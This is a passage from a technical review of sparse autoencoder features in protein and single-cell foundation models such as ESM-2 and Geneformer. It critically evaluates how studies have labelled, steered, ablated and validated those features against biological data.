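| Haptoglobin | Yes | No | Active | Inactive |
| Subtilisin | No | Yes | Inactive | Active |
| Haemoglobin | No | No | Inactive | Inactive |

A feature that responds to the peptidase S1 domain and one that responds to protease activity should both activate on trypsin and not on haemoglobin. Most proteins in an ordinary test are like one of these two, so the features give similar results. They should differ on haptoglobin, which has the domain but no protease activity. Matching features to Swiss-Prot domain annotations doesn't reveal this difference, because Swiss-Prot gives haptoglobin the peptidase S1 domain too.

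### Family-specific features in ESM-2

Adams and colleagues measured how closely features match protein families. They trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2, identified the InterPro family of the protein that most activated each feature, and tested how well the feature's activation predicted membership of that family. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 was above 0.7 at the best of nine thresholds. They first clustered the Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity so that near-copies couldn't inflate the score.

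One family-specific feature is strongly active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin and related antibiotics, but only weakly active on similar helices in other proteins. By contrast, a generic feature for disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, is active in proteins of many families.

Family-specific features were most common in the early-to-middle layers. Stronger sparsity and larger SAE dictionaries both produced more of them, so their number can't show how much of ESM-2's knowledge is about families.

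The classification also doesn't distinguish features for a family from features for a function. The beta-lactamase feature could be family-specific because it represents the family's ancestry or because it represents the ability to break down penicillin, which few other families have. Testing the feature on a second group of beta-lactamases, which use zinc and evolved separately, would help to decide between these explanations. A feature for a function that several families share would probably be classified as generic, along with features for disorder or single amino acids.

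Adams and colleagues also steered 168 family-specific features and found that the model's output changed least at positions conserved across the family. They take this as a sign that the steered model still accounts for conservation within the family. However, ESM-2's predictions are usually least uncertain at conserved positions, so steering almost any feature might leave those predictions unchanged.

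### Probes for heat stability and location

Adams and colleagues used a different method to connect features with properties that no database marks on individual residues. They averaged each feature's activation over a protein, fitted a linear model (a probe) to predict the property from these averages, and inspected the features with the largest weights. These probes predicted about as well as probes fitted to ESM-2's own activations.

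The heat stability analysis used the melting temperatures of 48,000 proteins from 13 species. In layer 24, the features with the largest weights mostly marked single amino acids. Arginine, tyrosine and leucine predicted higher melting temperatures, while glutamine, aspartate and threonine predicted lower ones. In layer 8, the feature with the largest positive weight marked water-repelling residues in the protein's core, which help hold a protein together.

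Adams and colleagues conclude that the prediction relies mostly on simple amino acid statistics, which could reflect the species as much as the protein. Organisms that live in hot places tend to have a different mix of amino acids across all their proteins, so a probe can predict a high melting temperature by recognising such an organism. Separating the training and test proteins by sequence doesn't prevent this, because the same species can appear in both sets. Testing within a single protein family can reduce this problem. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* did this for nanobodies, small antibody fragments from camels and their relatives. Features associated with high melting temperatures marked known stabilising residues and disulfide bonds, as well as some residues with no known role. Experts still had to interpret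 each feature by hand.

The probes for a protein's location in the cell found more specific signals. One of the top features for proteins in the nucleus marks a two-part signal that directs proteins there, even when the number of residues between the parts varies. The top feature for secreted proteins marks where the cell cuts off the signal peptide, a short tag that sends a protein out of the cell. Many unrelated proteins have signal peptides, so a feature that marks the cutting site in all of them would be tracking a function. But another of the top features for secreted proteins is active only on cuticle proteins, which form part of an insect's outer skeleton. That feature helps the probe because cuticle proteins are outside the cell, but a biologist couldn't use it to learn how they get there.

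### Who has run the decisive tests

The reviewers on PREreview asked for a systematic test of labelled SAE features on natural relatives that have lost their function, but nobody appears to have published one.

The closest experiment uses artificial mutants. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compared labelled features with the results of deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make thousands of versions of a protein, usually with one amino acid changed in each, and measure how well they work. Proteins had lost more function when the mutation reduced a feature's activation at more positions. Neither the SAEs nor the labels used the laboratory measurements, so this is good evidence that the features carry information about function.

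But a family feature could produce the same result. Harmful mutations tend to change conserved residues, which makes a protein look less typical of its family. In five experiments on kinases, activation dropped mainly in subdomain IX, which lies outside the catalytic loop and helps hold it in place. This is consistent with a feature that responds to a damaged fold rather than to catalysis.

Natural relatives would be a harder test, because haptoglobin and the pseudokinases have had millions of years to evolve consistent sequences. They have also often diverged further from the rest of their families than working enzymes have, which could weaken any feature's activation. A fair test would therefore compare them with working relatives that are equally distant.

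*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* partly tests whether a label holds across unrelated proteins that share a function. Biochemists sort enzymes by the reaction they catalyse into seven broad classes, each with many subclasses. The study removed each of 60 subclasses in turn, trained a classifier on the rest, and used it to predict the broad class of the removed enzymes. The classifier was right 47.7% of the time with SAE features, compared with 26.6% with three-letter fragments of the sequence.

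The study compares these results with the 14.3% chance of guessing the right class out of seven. Always answering "hydrolase" would probably do better than that, because hydrolases make up 23% of the full benchmark. The SAE features still did much better than either baseline. Recovery ranged from 68% for hydrolases to 23% for isomerases.

However, enzymes from different subclasses can still be related. Many hydrolases that catalyse different reactions share one fold and one ancestor, and the feature that best separates hydrolases from other enzymes includes that fold in its description. The best feature for oxidoreductases, the class that transfers electrons, also has a fold in its label. The classifier could therefore have detected a family of distant relatives that spans several subclasses. To rule this out, researchers would have to remove both the subclass and every protein with the same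 fold from the training data.

Individual labels would be simpler to test. A feature labelled "catalytic serine" should be active on the catalytic serine in both trypsin and subtilisin. Both enzymes have a glycine two positions before that serine, so the feature should also be inactive on non-catalytic serines with a glycine in the same position.

### Splitting data by sequence cluster

Keeping each cluster of similar sequences on one side of the train-test split can lower scores considerably. *VFUSE* (2026) trained probes to recognise proteins that help microbes cause disease, using the activations of RFD3, a protein design model. In one layer, a probe on SAE features had an AUC of 0.717 with a random split and 0.599 with a split by cluster. Guessing gives 0.5, so the probe lost more than half of its apparent advantage over guessing. The dataset had only 275 proteins and the scores varied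 a lot between test sets, but splitting by cluster also lowered the score in every other comparison reported for those proteins, including those on raw activations.

Protein function prediction in general depends heavily on having relatives of the protein in the training data. In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) trained a general-purpose language model to fold proteins and then to predict their Gene Ontology terms. The model's weighted F1 was 0.683 on all test proteins and 0.508 on those with less than 50% identity to any training protein. The strongest earlier system scored 0.666 and 0.511 on the same two sets, so RumiFold's lead came entirely from proteins with closer relatives in the training data. Lu and colleagues also labelled features of their model, accepting a label only if it did better on held-out proteins than an untrained dictionary did. Most of the labelled features detect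 a family or domain, and only some kinds of active site have their own feature.

The threshold determines how strict a split is. Adams and colleagues separated proteins at 25% identity for heat stability and 40% for another task. Lindsey and colleagues clustered whole phage genomes at 95%. This removes near-duplicates but is loose for phages, which often exchange genes, so two phages in different clusters can still share a nearly identical gene.

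Even a 25% identity threshold leaves distant relatives in both the training and test sets, since proteins can keep the same fold even when their sequences have diverged further. In the enzyme study, BLAST found no relative in the training data for 123 of 974 test proteins. For 62% of these, the top five predictions from SAE features included the correct subclass. This is useful for annotating proteins that BLAST can't match. But more sensitive methods that compare family profiles or structures might well find relatives for many of the 123.

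## Testing what a feature does in the model and in the cell

Researchers can test whether a model uses a feature by changing the feature and checking whether the model's output changes as expected from its label. They can test whether the feature reflects real biology by comparing it with the results of an experiment on cells or proteins. Papers often call both kinds of result "causal", but a feature can pass one test and fail the other. In *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, Kendiukhov (2026) calls the first kind "model-internal causality" and the second "biological causality".

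### Steering glycines in ESM-2

Collagen, the main protein in skin and tendon, has a glycine at every third residue. Simon and Zou found three features that are active on the glycines in such repeats. If ESM-2 uses these features to predict the repeat, increasing their activation on one glycine should raise the probability it assigns to glycine three positions later.

Simon and Zou tested this on a short sequence, MGPP?PP, where the question mark is a masked residue. They fixed the features at a chosen value $c$ on the glycine and left everything else unchanged, including the SAE's reconstruction error. The model's vector at that position becomes

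$$\mathbf{x}'=\mathbf{x}+(c-f_j)\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

so steering simply moves the vector along the feature's direction. The predicted probability of glycine rose both at the steered position and at the masked one. Simon and Zou then steered three features that detect glycine in general, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. These raised the probability only at the steered position. The periodic features also affected later repeats, with a weaker effect at each one.

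The comparison works well because both groups of features are active on glycine, but only the periodic label predicts an effect three positions away. It is less clear that the effect is limited to every third position, because the only masked residue was one where the repeat has a glycine. At the other positions, the input to ESM-2 already contained a proline, so the model was unlikely to predict anything else. Masking one of those prolines would show whether the features also raise the predicted probability of glycine there.

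Steering also doesn't show that ESM-2 normally relies on the features, since a large push along many directions could change the output. Even SAEs whose directions stayed close to random ones edited facts in a language model about as well as trained SAEs. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance, where changing a component changes the behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component does. The glycine test gives some evidence about role because the label predicted where the effect would appear. Few labels allow such a clear prediction. Simon and Zou chose glycine repeats because the result is easy to see in the sequence, whereas no single letter would show the effect of steering a binding-site feature.

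### Removing features from Geneformer

Ablation sets $c$ to zero, which tests whether the model relies on a feature at its ordinary strength. Kendiukhov did this for 50 richly annotated features in layer 11 of Geneformer, using 200 cells for each. After zeroing a feature, Kendiukhov ran the remaining layers and measured the change in the model's output scores (logits) at each gene's position. The specificity ratio compares genes in the feature's annotated set, called target genes, with all the others:

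$$R=\frac{|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{target}}|}{|\overline{\Delta}_{\text{other}}|}$$

Here $\overline{\Delta}$ is the average change over a group of genes. A ratio of 1 means the two average changes were equally large. The median ratio was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features (60%) had a ratio above 2. Six were above 10, and the highest was 114.5.

Kendiukhov also reports that the average change was 23 times larger for target genes (−0.116) than for others (−0.005). The median ratio is a better summary because one feature distorts these averages. Feature 1023, for mitotic spindle microtubules, changed its target genes by −2.799, nearly half of the total for all 50 features. It changed other genes by −0.367, which is larger in magnitude than the total for all 50, so the remaining 49 must have had a slightly positive average.

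The ratio has a similar weakness because it averages the changes before removing their signs, so increases and decreases can cancel out. If removing a feature changes four other genes by +0.2, −0.2, +0.2 and −0.208, their average change is −0.002. A change of −0.2 in the target genes then gives a ratio of 100, although the other genes changed by about as much. The feature with the ratio of 114.5 changed its target genes by −0.208 and the others by an average of +0.002, so cancellation could explain its ratio.

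The ratio expected by chance isn't necessarily 1. Suppose an ablation moves each gene's score up or down at random, and we average over 20 target genes and 2,000 others. The smaller group's average will typically be ten times further from zero, so the median ratio would be about 10. Real ablations also move many genes in the same direction, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Kendiukhov doesn't report a control using random gene sets of the same size, which would show the ratio expected by chance.

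The ratio also does not reflect the direction of the effect. Feature 4516 has the same label as feature 1023, but removing feature 4516 raised the scores of its target genes by 0.672. Both features count as specific, although a label that describes what a feature contributes should predict whether removing it raises or lowers those scores.

### Effects that follow from where a feature is active

Some of the specificity comes from the method itself. Zeroing a feature subtracts $f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j$ from the model's vector, so it directly changes only the positions where the feature is active. The 20 genes used to label the feature are those on which it is most active, so zeroing it will tend to affect them most, even if the model does not use what they have in common.

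In the table's invented example, the change depends only on activity. The input has 2,000 genes, 40 of which are in the labelled set.

| | Genes in the set | Change per gene | Genes outside the set | Change per gene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 15 | −0.20 | 60 | −0.20 |
| Feature inactive | 25 | −0.01 | 1,900 | −0.01 |
| All | 40 | −0.081 | 1,960 | −0.016 |

The ratio is about 5, more than twice the atlas's median. But within each row, genes in the set change exactly as much as genes outside it. The set's average is higher only because the feature is active on a larger share of the set's genes.

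A better control would take the genes in the same row on which the feature is inactive and compare those in the labelled set with those outside it, matched for expression. A larger effect on the genes in the set would mean that later layers carry the feature's influence to related genes, as happens with the glycines in ESM-2. Researchers could also subtract a vector of the same length in a random direction at the same positions. If this disturbed the target genes just as much, the effect would come from where the change was made and not from the feature's direction.

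Kendiukhov ablated 50 features in layer 7 of scGPT. The median ratio was 0.98, the mean was 1.02, and none exceeded 2. This is weak evidence against scGPT's features, because Kendiukhov hadn't saved the cells' expression values and gave every gene the value 1.0 instead. The features may not have been active on their usual genes with this input. Recording the activations during the test would have shown whether there was any activity to ablate.

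Kendiukhov's circuit-tracing paper has a better baseline for the related question of whether removing a feature affects later features with similar labels. In Geneformer, 52.4% of connected pairs of labelled features shared a database term. Kendiukhov shuffled the terms among features in the same layer to estimate the chance rate. Across four combinations of model, cells and SAE, the observed rates were 2.9 to 6.2 times the estimated chance rate.

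The 52.4% partly reflects the choice of richly annotated starting features. When Kendiukhov repeated the analysis with 20 features drawn at random from those with annotations, the rate fell to between 21.5% and 26.3%, still at least 2.5 times the chance rate. Shuffling the terms doesn't remove the other problem, which is that an ablation mostly affects later features that are active on the same genes, and features with similar gene lists get similar terms.

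### Removing several features at once

If two features carry the same information, removing one may have little effect because the model can still use the other. Kendiukhov tested this in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping* by removing related features together. For features A and B, the redundancy ratio is the effect of removing both divided by the sum of their separate effects. A ratio of 1 means the effects are additive, while a lower ratio suggests overlap.

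The median was 0.74 for pairs, and the average was 0.59 for triplets from the same pathway. Across eight triplets, Kendiukhov examined 5,000 effects on features in the last layer. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects in 94.1% of cases and larger in only seven. Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is massively redundant and that a third feature from a pathway adds almost nothing.

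The one triplet that combined two pathways, DNA damage and mitosis, had a ratio of 0.56. If the shortfall came from features from the same pathway duplicating each other, features from different pathways should overlap less. But DNA damage and mitosis are closely linked in dividing cells, so triplets from unrelated pathways would be a better test.

The way Kendiukhov measures effects could also produce these ratios without any redundancy. In the tracing experiments, the effect is Cohen's $d$, here the average change across cells divided by the standard deviation of that change. Suppose the features have equal effects that simply add up in every cell, and vary independently from cell to cell. Removing $m$ of them multiplies the average change by $m$, but the standard deviation only by $\sqrt m$. The ratio is then

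$$\frac{m\mu/(\sqrt m\,\sigma)}{m\,(\mu/\sigma)}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for one feature. This gives 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triplets, almost the same as the observed 0.74 and 0.59. If Kendiukhov used Cohen's $d$ here too, the results are about what fully additive features would give. Comparing the average changes without dividing by the standard deviation would settle the matter.

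Redundancy is still a good reason to interpret a failed ablation cautiously. Hu and colleagues point out that when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components can partly compensate, so the measured effect reflects both the removal and the model's response to it. In the circuit-tracing paper, Kendiukhov draws nearly the opposite conclusion about Geneformer. Removing a feature lowered the later feature's activation in 80.1% of connections, which Kendiukhov takes as a sign that features mostly carry necessary information. Both conclusions could be partly true, since a later feature can depend on several earlier ones.

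### Steering cells towards maturity

Kendiukhov also steered 14 Geneformer features that are more active in mature immune cells than in immature ones, multiplying each feature's activation in immature cells by 2 or 5 and checking whether the model's output moved closer to the expression pattern of mature cells. We would expect all 14 features to move the output in that direction.

At a factor of 5, five features shifted cells towards maturity on average and nine shifted them away from it. The three features from layer 17 shifted every cell towards maturity. Kendiukhov interprets the difference between layers as evidence that late layers drive cells to mature while earlier ones mostly keep them from maturing.

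A simpler explanation is that layer 17 is Geneformer's last layer, so a change there acts almost directly on the output. If a feature's direction raises the scores of genes typical of mature cells, amplifying it will make the output look more mature. A change in an earlier layer passes through more of the model, which can transform it in ways that the feature's activity doesn't predict. The shifts were measured only in the model, not in real cells, and they were tiny, at most about 0.003 on a similarity scale from −1 to 1. Without random directions for comparison, it is hard to say how unusual they are.

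### Gene knockdowns in K562 cells

For a comparison with living cells, Kendiukhov used a published experiment on K562 cells. The experiment used CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which blocks a chosen gene's transcription so that the cell makes less of its RNA. Kendiukhov ran 20 cells from each of 100 knockdowns through Geneformer; 48 of the knockdowns targeted transcription factors listed in TRRUST. The atlas compares these cells' layer 11 features with those of unaltered cells.

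Of the 100 knockdowns, 92 changed at least one feature, with an average of 2.54 features each. This shows that the features are sensitive to the altered cells, but the knockdown had already changed the expression values that Geneformer received, so an untrained model might respond too. Small groups of cells also differ by chance, for example in how many are dividing. Running groups of 20 unaltered cells through the same test would show how often a feature appears to respond without a knockdown.

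Kendiukhov then tested whether each transcription factor's known targets, as listed in TRRUST, were enriched among the top genes of the features that changed. Only 3 of 48 factors (6.2%) passed, far below the 30% Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success.

To test whether the poor results came from training the SAE on leukaemia cells, Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture of K562 cells and normal immune, kidney and lung cells. In layer 11, 5 of 48 factors passed, compared with none in the first layer, four in layer 5 and one in layer 17.

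Five factors passed only with the new SAE (ATF5, BRCA1, GATA1, RBMX and NFRKB), and three passed only with the old one (MAX, PHB2 and SRF). If each of these eight changes had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would be common.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer and scGPT encode which genes are active together but very little about which genes control which. Genes can be active together without one controlling the other. If one transcription factor switches on genes A and B, for example, their expression will rise and fall together, but knocking down A need not affect B. Training rewards a model for using A to predict B whether or not A controls B.

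### What the knockdown test can detect

The low pass rate could come from the test as well as from the model. With 20 cells per knockdown, each target gene appears at most 20 times. Kendiukhov compared activations across gene positions, and each cell has about 2,000. If a factor has ten targets in a cell, they make up 0.5% of those positions. A change confined to the targets could easily be too small to reach the test's threshold.

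The target lists also limit the test. TRRUST is incomplete, and many of its records come from other cell types, so a feature could respond to genes that the factor controls in K562 and still fail. Even GATA1, a major regulator of red blood cell genes that is active in K562, passed with only one of the two SAEs.

Kendiukhov also doesn't state how many factors would pass by chance, and the methods don't mention a correction for multiple tests at this step. Suppose the background has 4,000 genes, each responding feature has a list of 20 top genes, and each factor has 20 recorded targets. Two targets must then appear on the same list for a p-value below 0.05. With an average of 2.54 lists per factor, we would expect about 0.5 of the 48 factors to pass by chance. If each factor had only eight recorded targets, one match would be enough, and about five factors would pass by chance. Depending on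 the lists, three passes could be slightly more or slightly fewer than expected by chance.

Kendiukhov argues that the small gain from the mixed-tissue SAE shows that Geneformer is the bottleneck. But that comparison varied only the SAE's training data. The SAE's design, the target lists and the 20 cells per knockdown stayed the same, so any of them could be the bottleneck instead. A positive control would apply the enrichment test to the measured expression changes. If the genes that changed in those 20 cells weren't enriched for TRRUST targets, we couldn't expect a feature's genes to be.

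A more fundamental problem is that Geneformer receives the already altered cell, including any effects on the targets, so it doesn't have to predict the result of the knockdown. A model that had learned only co-expression could pass if its features followed those changes. A more direct test would remove the transcription factor from the input for an unaltered cell and compare the changes Geneformer predicts with those measured in real knockdowns.

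### Larger tests of co-expression and regulation

The circuit-tracing work comes closer to this. Kendiukhov predicted that knocking down gene A would lower the expression of gene B if removing a feature with A among its top genes lowered the activation of a later feature with B among its top genes. In an earlier preprint of the paper, this gave 282,250 gene pairs to compare with the K562 experiment. The predicted direction was right for 56.4% of them, but the predicted and measured effect sizes were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.038).

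Even 56.4% turned out to be roughly what chance would give. About 85% of the predictions were negative, and so were 53–59% of the measured changes. At the upper end of that range, unrelated signs would agree

$$0.85\times0.59+0.15\times0.41\approx56\%$$

of the time. The published version corrects for this and finds an excess of only 0.03 percentage points in K562 and 0.35 in RPE1, a non-cancerous human cell line. This is better evidence for Kendiukhov's conclusion than the 48-factor test. It covers far more genes and a second cell line, and doesn't depend on TRRUST. It still relies on turning connections between features into predictions about individual genes, a step that could lose information the model has.

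The published paper also compares its predicted pairs with ChIP-seq data, which show where transcription factors bind to DNA in cells. The predicted pairs appeared in these data 2.06 times as often as expected from the background, compared with only 1.12 times for TRRUST. This suggests that TRRUST's gaps did hide some agreement. But 37.5% of all possible pairs were in the ChIP-seq data, and many factors tend to bind near expressed genes. If the predicted pairs mostly involve expressed genes while the background includes silent ones, the enrichment could arise even if the model had learned nothing about regulation. The paper concludes that the connections fit co-expression and are "weakly but detectably enriched" for direct regulation.

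In *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, Kendiukhov (2026) found a similar split in the models' attention between recovering known regulatory pairs and predicting which genes respond to a knockdown. The two can differ because a cell may compensate for the loss of a regulator, so a real target hardly changes. Geneformer's late attention layers recovered some known pairs, but layer 13 predicted responses only about as well as ordinary correlation (AUC 0.704 versus 0.703).

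The variability of each gene's expression did much better, with an AUC of 0.881, even though it doesn't depend on which gene the experimenters knocked down. Adding attention scores to a few such gene statistics didn't improve the predictions. Changes are easier to detect in variable genes, so a knockdown experiment partly measures which genes change easily. Any feature-based method therefore needs to beat these simple statistics before its success counts as evidence of regulatory knowledge.

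So far, nobody has shown that these features contain useful information about gene regulation, but that doesn't prove Geneformer lacks it. There is even less evidence about scGPT, because the 48-factor test used only Geneformer. Kendiukhov suggests including the results of perturbation experiments in training, which would reward a model for distinguishing a gene's regulators from genes that merely vary with it.

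### Mutations that silence ESM-2 features

Protein features have matched laboratory measurements better. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2*, the ICML 2026 study of mutated proteins described earlier, found that proteins had lost more function when the mutation lowered a labelled feature's activation at more residues.

Suppose a kinase feature is active on 40 residues. If one mutation lowers its activation at 30 of them and another lowers it at two, the first mutation should do more damage.

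This test avoids the main problem with the knockdown comparison because ESM-2 receives only the mutated sequence, with no information about whether the protein still works. If a feature's activation falls at unchanged residues, the drop comes from how ESM-2 processes the mutation. The drop is therefore a prediction about the protein, though, as with the kinases, it may not be a prediction about catalysis.

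The study doesn't establish how much the features add to simpler predictors. ESM-2 can score a mutation by comparing the probabilities it gives to the new and original amino acids. If the count of silenced residues gave no information beyond that score, the labelled features could help explain a prediction but would not improve it.

A correlation with function also doesn't show that ESM-2 uses the features. To test whether the model uses a feature and whether that feature reflects protein function, researchers could remove a kinase feature from ESM-2 and have the model score the same mutations again. If its scores then agreed less well with laboratory measurements on kinases, but just as well with those on other proteins, ESM-2 would be using the feature to make predictions that hold in the laboratory. *Improving Variant Effect Prediction by Steering Sparse Mechanistic Features* (2026) takes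 a related approach, changing SAE features to improve predictions of mutations' effects. An improvement would show that the features influence those predictions, but it would support a feature's label only if the gains appeared in the proteins and positions that the label names.

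## Features that match no known annotation

Many features match nothing in the databases researchers check. Less than 20% of Simon and Zou's ESM-2 features match a Swiss-Prot concept. In Kendiukhov's atlas, 41% to 55% of the features in each Geneformer layer have no significant term, and 69% of scGPT features overall have none.

These figures depend on the test for a match as well as the model, so the same feature could easily count as annotated in one study and unannotated in another. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* trained new SAEs on the same small ESM-2 model and compared the features with InterPro's residue annotations. It accepted any match that was significantly better than one with shuffled activations. By this standard, 42% of the features in layer 2 and 68% in layer 6 had a match.

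"Unannotated" also differs from "novel" in Kendiukhov's atlas, where "novel" refers to the SVD comparison described earlier. More than half of the atlas's novel features have a database match.

### What an unmatched feature may be

The feature may be noise, a direction that training happened to settle on, with no particular meaning. Getting similar top 20 genes from two halves of the cells doesn't rule this out, because even a random direction lies closer to some genes' vectors than to others and would give similar lists too. Retraining the SAE from another seed is a better test. If the feature reappears, it is unlikely to be noise, but a feature that doesn't reappear may still be one of several ways to divide a meaningful region.

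The feature may also capture a fragment of a known concept. Suppose an SAE divides a pathway of 60 genes among 30 features, each with two of the genes in its top 20. With a background of 20,000 genes, each match has a p-value of about 0.0016, which is too high to remain significant after correction for thousands of terms. Researchers could pool the gene lists of features that are active in the same cells and test the combined list.

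A feature can also mix several known concepts. If it is active on every example of three unrelated kinds of domain, and equally often on each kind, its precision for each is one third and its F1 is exactly 0.5, so it fails Simon and Zou's threshold for all three. Sorting the active examples into groups of similar proteins and testing each group separately should reveal the mixture.

Some features may reflect a real statistical regularity that has no function. A DNA feature might respond to the codons that one group of bacteria happens to prefer, and a single-cell feature might mark a laboratory batch. Testing a DNA feature on shuffled sequences with the same composition can identify the simplest cases, because a feature that responds only to composition will be just as active on them. Shared ancestry is harder to rule out, since closely related species have similar DNA even where it does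 nothing. But if the pattern has survived in distant relatives while the sequence around it has changed, it probably matters to the organism.

The remaining possibility is that the feature represents unrecorded biology. Ruling out the other explanations would make this more likely, but establishing it would still require testing a prediction in a cell or a test tube. For example, if a feature marks an unknown binding site, mutating the residues where it activates should weaken binding without unfolding the protein. Measuring binding requires knowing what the protein binds, which can be hard to determine. A cell growth assay can be run without that knowledge, but it would only show that the residues matter, not what they do.

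### Shared modules in the Geneformer atlas

Kendiukhov looked for indirect evidence that unannotated features are biological by checking whether they are active together with annotated ones. The measure is pointwise mutual information,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

where $P(i)$ is the share of positions at which feature $i$ is active and $P(i,j)$ is the share at which both features are. An average Geneformer feature is active at 0.7% of the roughly four million positions, so two unrelated features would coincide at about 200 of them. If they coincide at 400, their PMI is 1.

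Kendiukhov linked pairs of features whose pointwise mutual information was higher than permuted data would give, then used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting network into modules. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of the unannotated features were in a module that also contained annotated ones.

That figure is not very informative. Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together hold 96.0% to 99.5% of all features, so unannotated features belong to modules about as often as any others do. A typical module has several hundred features, and about half of all features have labels, so a module with no annotated feature would be very unlikely. The individual links are not selective either, since the first layer has about 446,000, roughly 190 per feature.

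Kendiukhov acknowledges that shared module membership may be nearly unavoidable, that features may be active together for purely statistical reasons, and that no perturbation experiment tested the result, but still interprets it as evidence that most unannotated features are not random noise. Even this seems too strong, because a random direction would also be active on particular genes, and since other features would be active on the same genes, it would probably join a module too. Running the analysis on an SAE with random directions would show how often this happens.

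Kendiukhov also grouped unannotated features by the overlap between their gene lists, and only 2% to 3% formed clusters of their own. Kendiukhov had set a target of at least 10% but rated it as partly met because of the module result. The clusters include ribosomal proteins and the assembly of mitochondrial complexes, both of which the Gene Ontology covers well, so these features look more like failures of the enrichment test than unrecorded biology.

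In Kendiukhov's drawings of the network, features with few annotations tend to sit near the centre, between the modules. They may be linked to several modules at once, as would be expected if they were mixtures or represented something general, such as high expression.

A feature's specific neighbours would be more informative than its module. Researchers could hide the labels of some annotated features and predict each label from the feature's most strongly linked neighbours, excluding those whose gene lists overlap with its own. If these predictions were more accurate than predictions from random members of the same module, the same method could suggest labels for unannotated features.

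### Missing records and new functions

A feature that does have a label can help find annotations missing from a database. Simon and Zou's Nudix and peptidase S1 features each led to a protein whose annotation was missing from Swiss-Prot but present in InterPro.

The reviewers on PREreview asked why the Nudix protein was unannotated, and whether BLAST or TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, would have supplied the label. The InterPro entries partly answer this, because they came from sequence comparison alone, so biologists didn't need an SAE to find the two proteins. The entries confirm only that each protein has the motif or domain somewhere, not that it lies where the feature is active.

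SAE features could still help curators find missing annotations more quickly. How useful they would be depends on what share of a feature's unannotated activations turn out to be correct, which we can't estimate from a few chosen examples.

The glycosyltransferase feature (9046) led to a more specific prediction. Most proteins that activate it have written evidence that they transfer sugars, but no annotated binding sites. One protein has annotated sites for magnesium and for UDP-GlcNAc, the molecule that carries the sugar, next to the residues where the feature is active. Simon and Zou suggest that the corresponding residues in the other proteins bind the same molecules, but note that this needs further validation. Biologists often make the same kind of inference by aligning a protein with an annotated relative.

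In all three cases, the label came from proteins whose function was already known. Transferring a label can complete the records for a known function, but it can't reveal one nobody has described. Unmatched features might reveal such a function, but they have no label to transfer.

### Describing features by shape

Researchers can describe an unmatched feature by the shape of the protein where it is active. The geometric annotation study used each protein's AlphaFold structure to calculate 44 numbers for the 21 residues around every position. These numbers include how sharply the chain bends and twists, how many other residues are close by, and the rough amino acid composition. For each feature, the study trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where the feature is active.

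The study scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which is roughly the average precision as the classifier lowers its threshold and accepts more residues. Features are active on about 1% of residues, so random guessing scores about 0.01.

| ESM-2 layer | Features with a significant geometric match | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.3 | Of these, PR-AUC above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
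| 2 | 84.4% | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 6.1% |
| 6 | 94.5% | 8.1% | 1.6% |

The high percentages in the first column mean only that geometry predicts most features better than chance. With so many residues, even a very weak relationship is statistically significant. The study focuses on features with a score above 0.3, which are a small minority in every layer. For most features, local shape is at best a small part of the description.

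When the method works, it can separate features that share a database label. InterPro's label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain" is correct for four features in layer 4 but doesn't distinguish between them. On one human protein, two of them are active on different parts of a helix-rich region, a third on the stretches connecting two such regions, and the fourth on the helices that follow.

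The study then applied the classifiers, without retraining, to proteins from 50,000 families known only from environmental DNA. In layer 6, 420 of the 10,240 features had a median score above 0.5 on the new proteins that activated them. These descriptions aren't limited to well-studied proteins, although AlphaFold's structures are less reliable for the new families. But a biologist can't tell what a protein does from a description such as "two strand-rich regions joined by a turn".

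AlphaFold also learned from protein sequences, so its structures are not fully independent of what ESM-2 learned. The study acknowledges this possible circularity and includes a small check with experimentally determined structures.

The study tested whether ESM-2 uses the geometric features by removing some of them and examining which pairs of residues the model predicted to be in contact. It reports that for a significant proportion of 200 features, removal changed the geometry more than removing control features with similar sparsity did. The detailed example is hard to interpret because the main text reports that removing feature 373 lowered the predicted probability of contact between residues a few dozen positions apart, but the figure caption describes an increase.

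### Describing features by sequence pattern

*MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* describes features by the amino acids they prefer. Its method, MotifAE, changes how the SAE is trained. Functional motifs usually span several nearby residues, whereas an ordinary SAE feature may be active at isolated positions. MotifAE therefore adds a smoothness penalty:

$$D_i=\big(\lVert\mathbf{f}_{i+1}-\mathbf{f}_i\rVert_1,\ \lVert\mathbf{f}_{i+2}-\mathbf{f}_i\rVert_1,\ \lVert\mathbf{f}_{i+3}-\mathbf{f}_i\rVert_1\big)$$

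$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}}=\frac{1}{n-3}\sum_{i=1}^{n-3}\operatorname{softmin}(D_i)\cdot D_i$$

Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the sparse code at residue $i$ and $n$ is the length of the protein. $D_i$ holds the differences between that code and the codes of the next three residues. The softmin gives most weight to the smallest difference, so the penalty is low if the residue's code is close to at least one of the three. This allows patterns that skip a residue, as in a strand whose side chains alternate between two faces.

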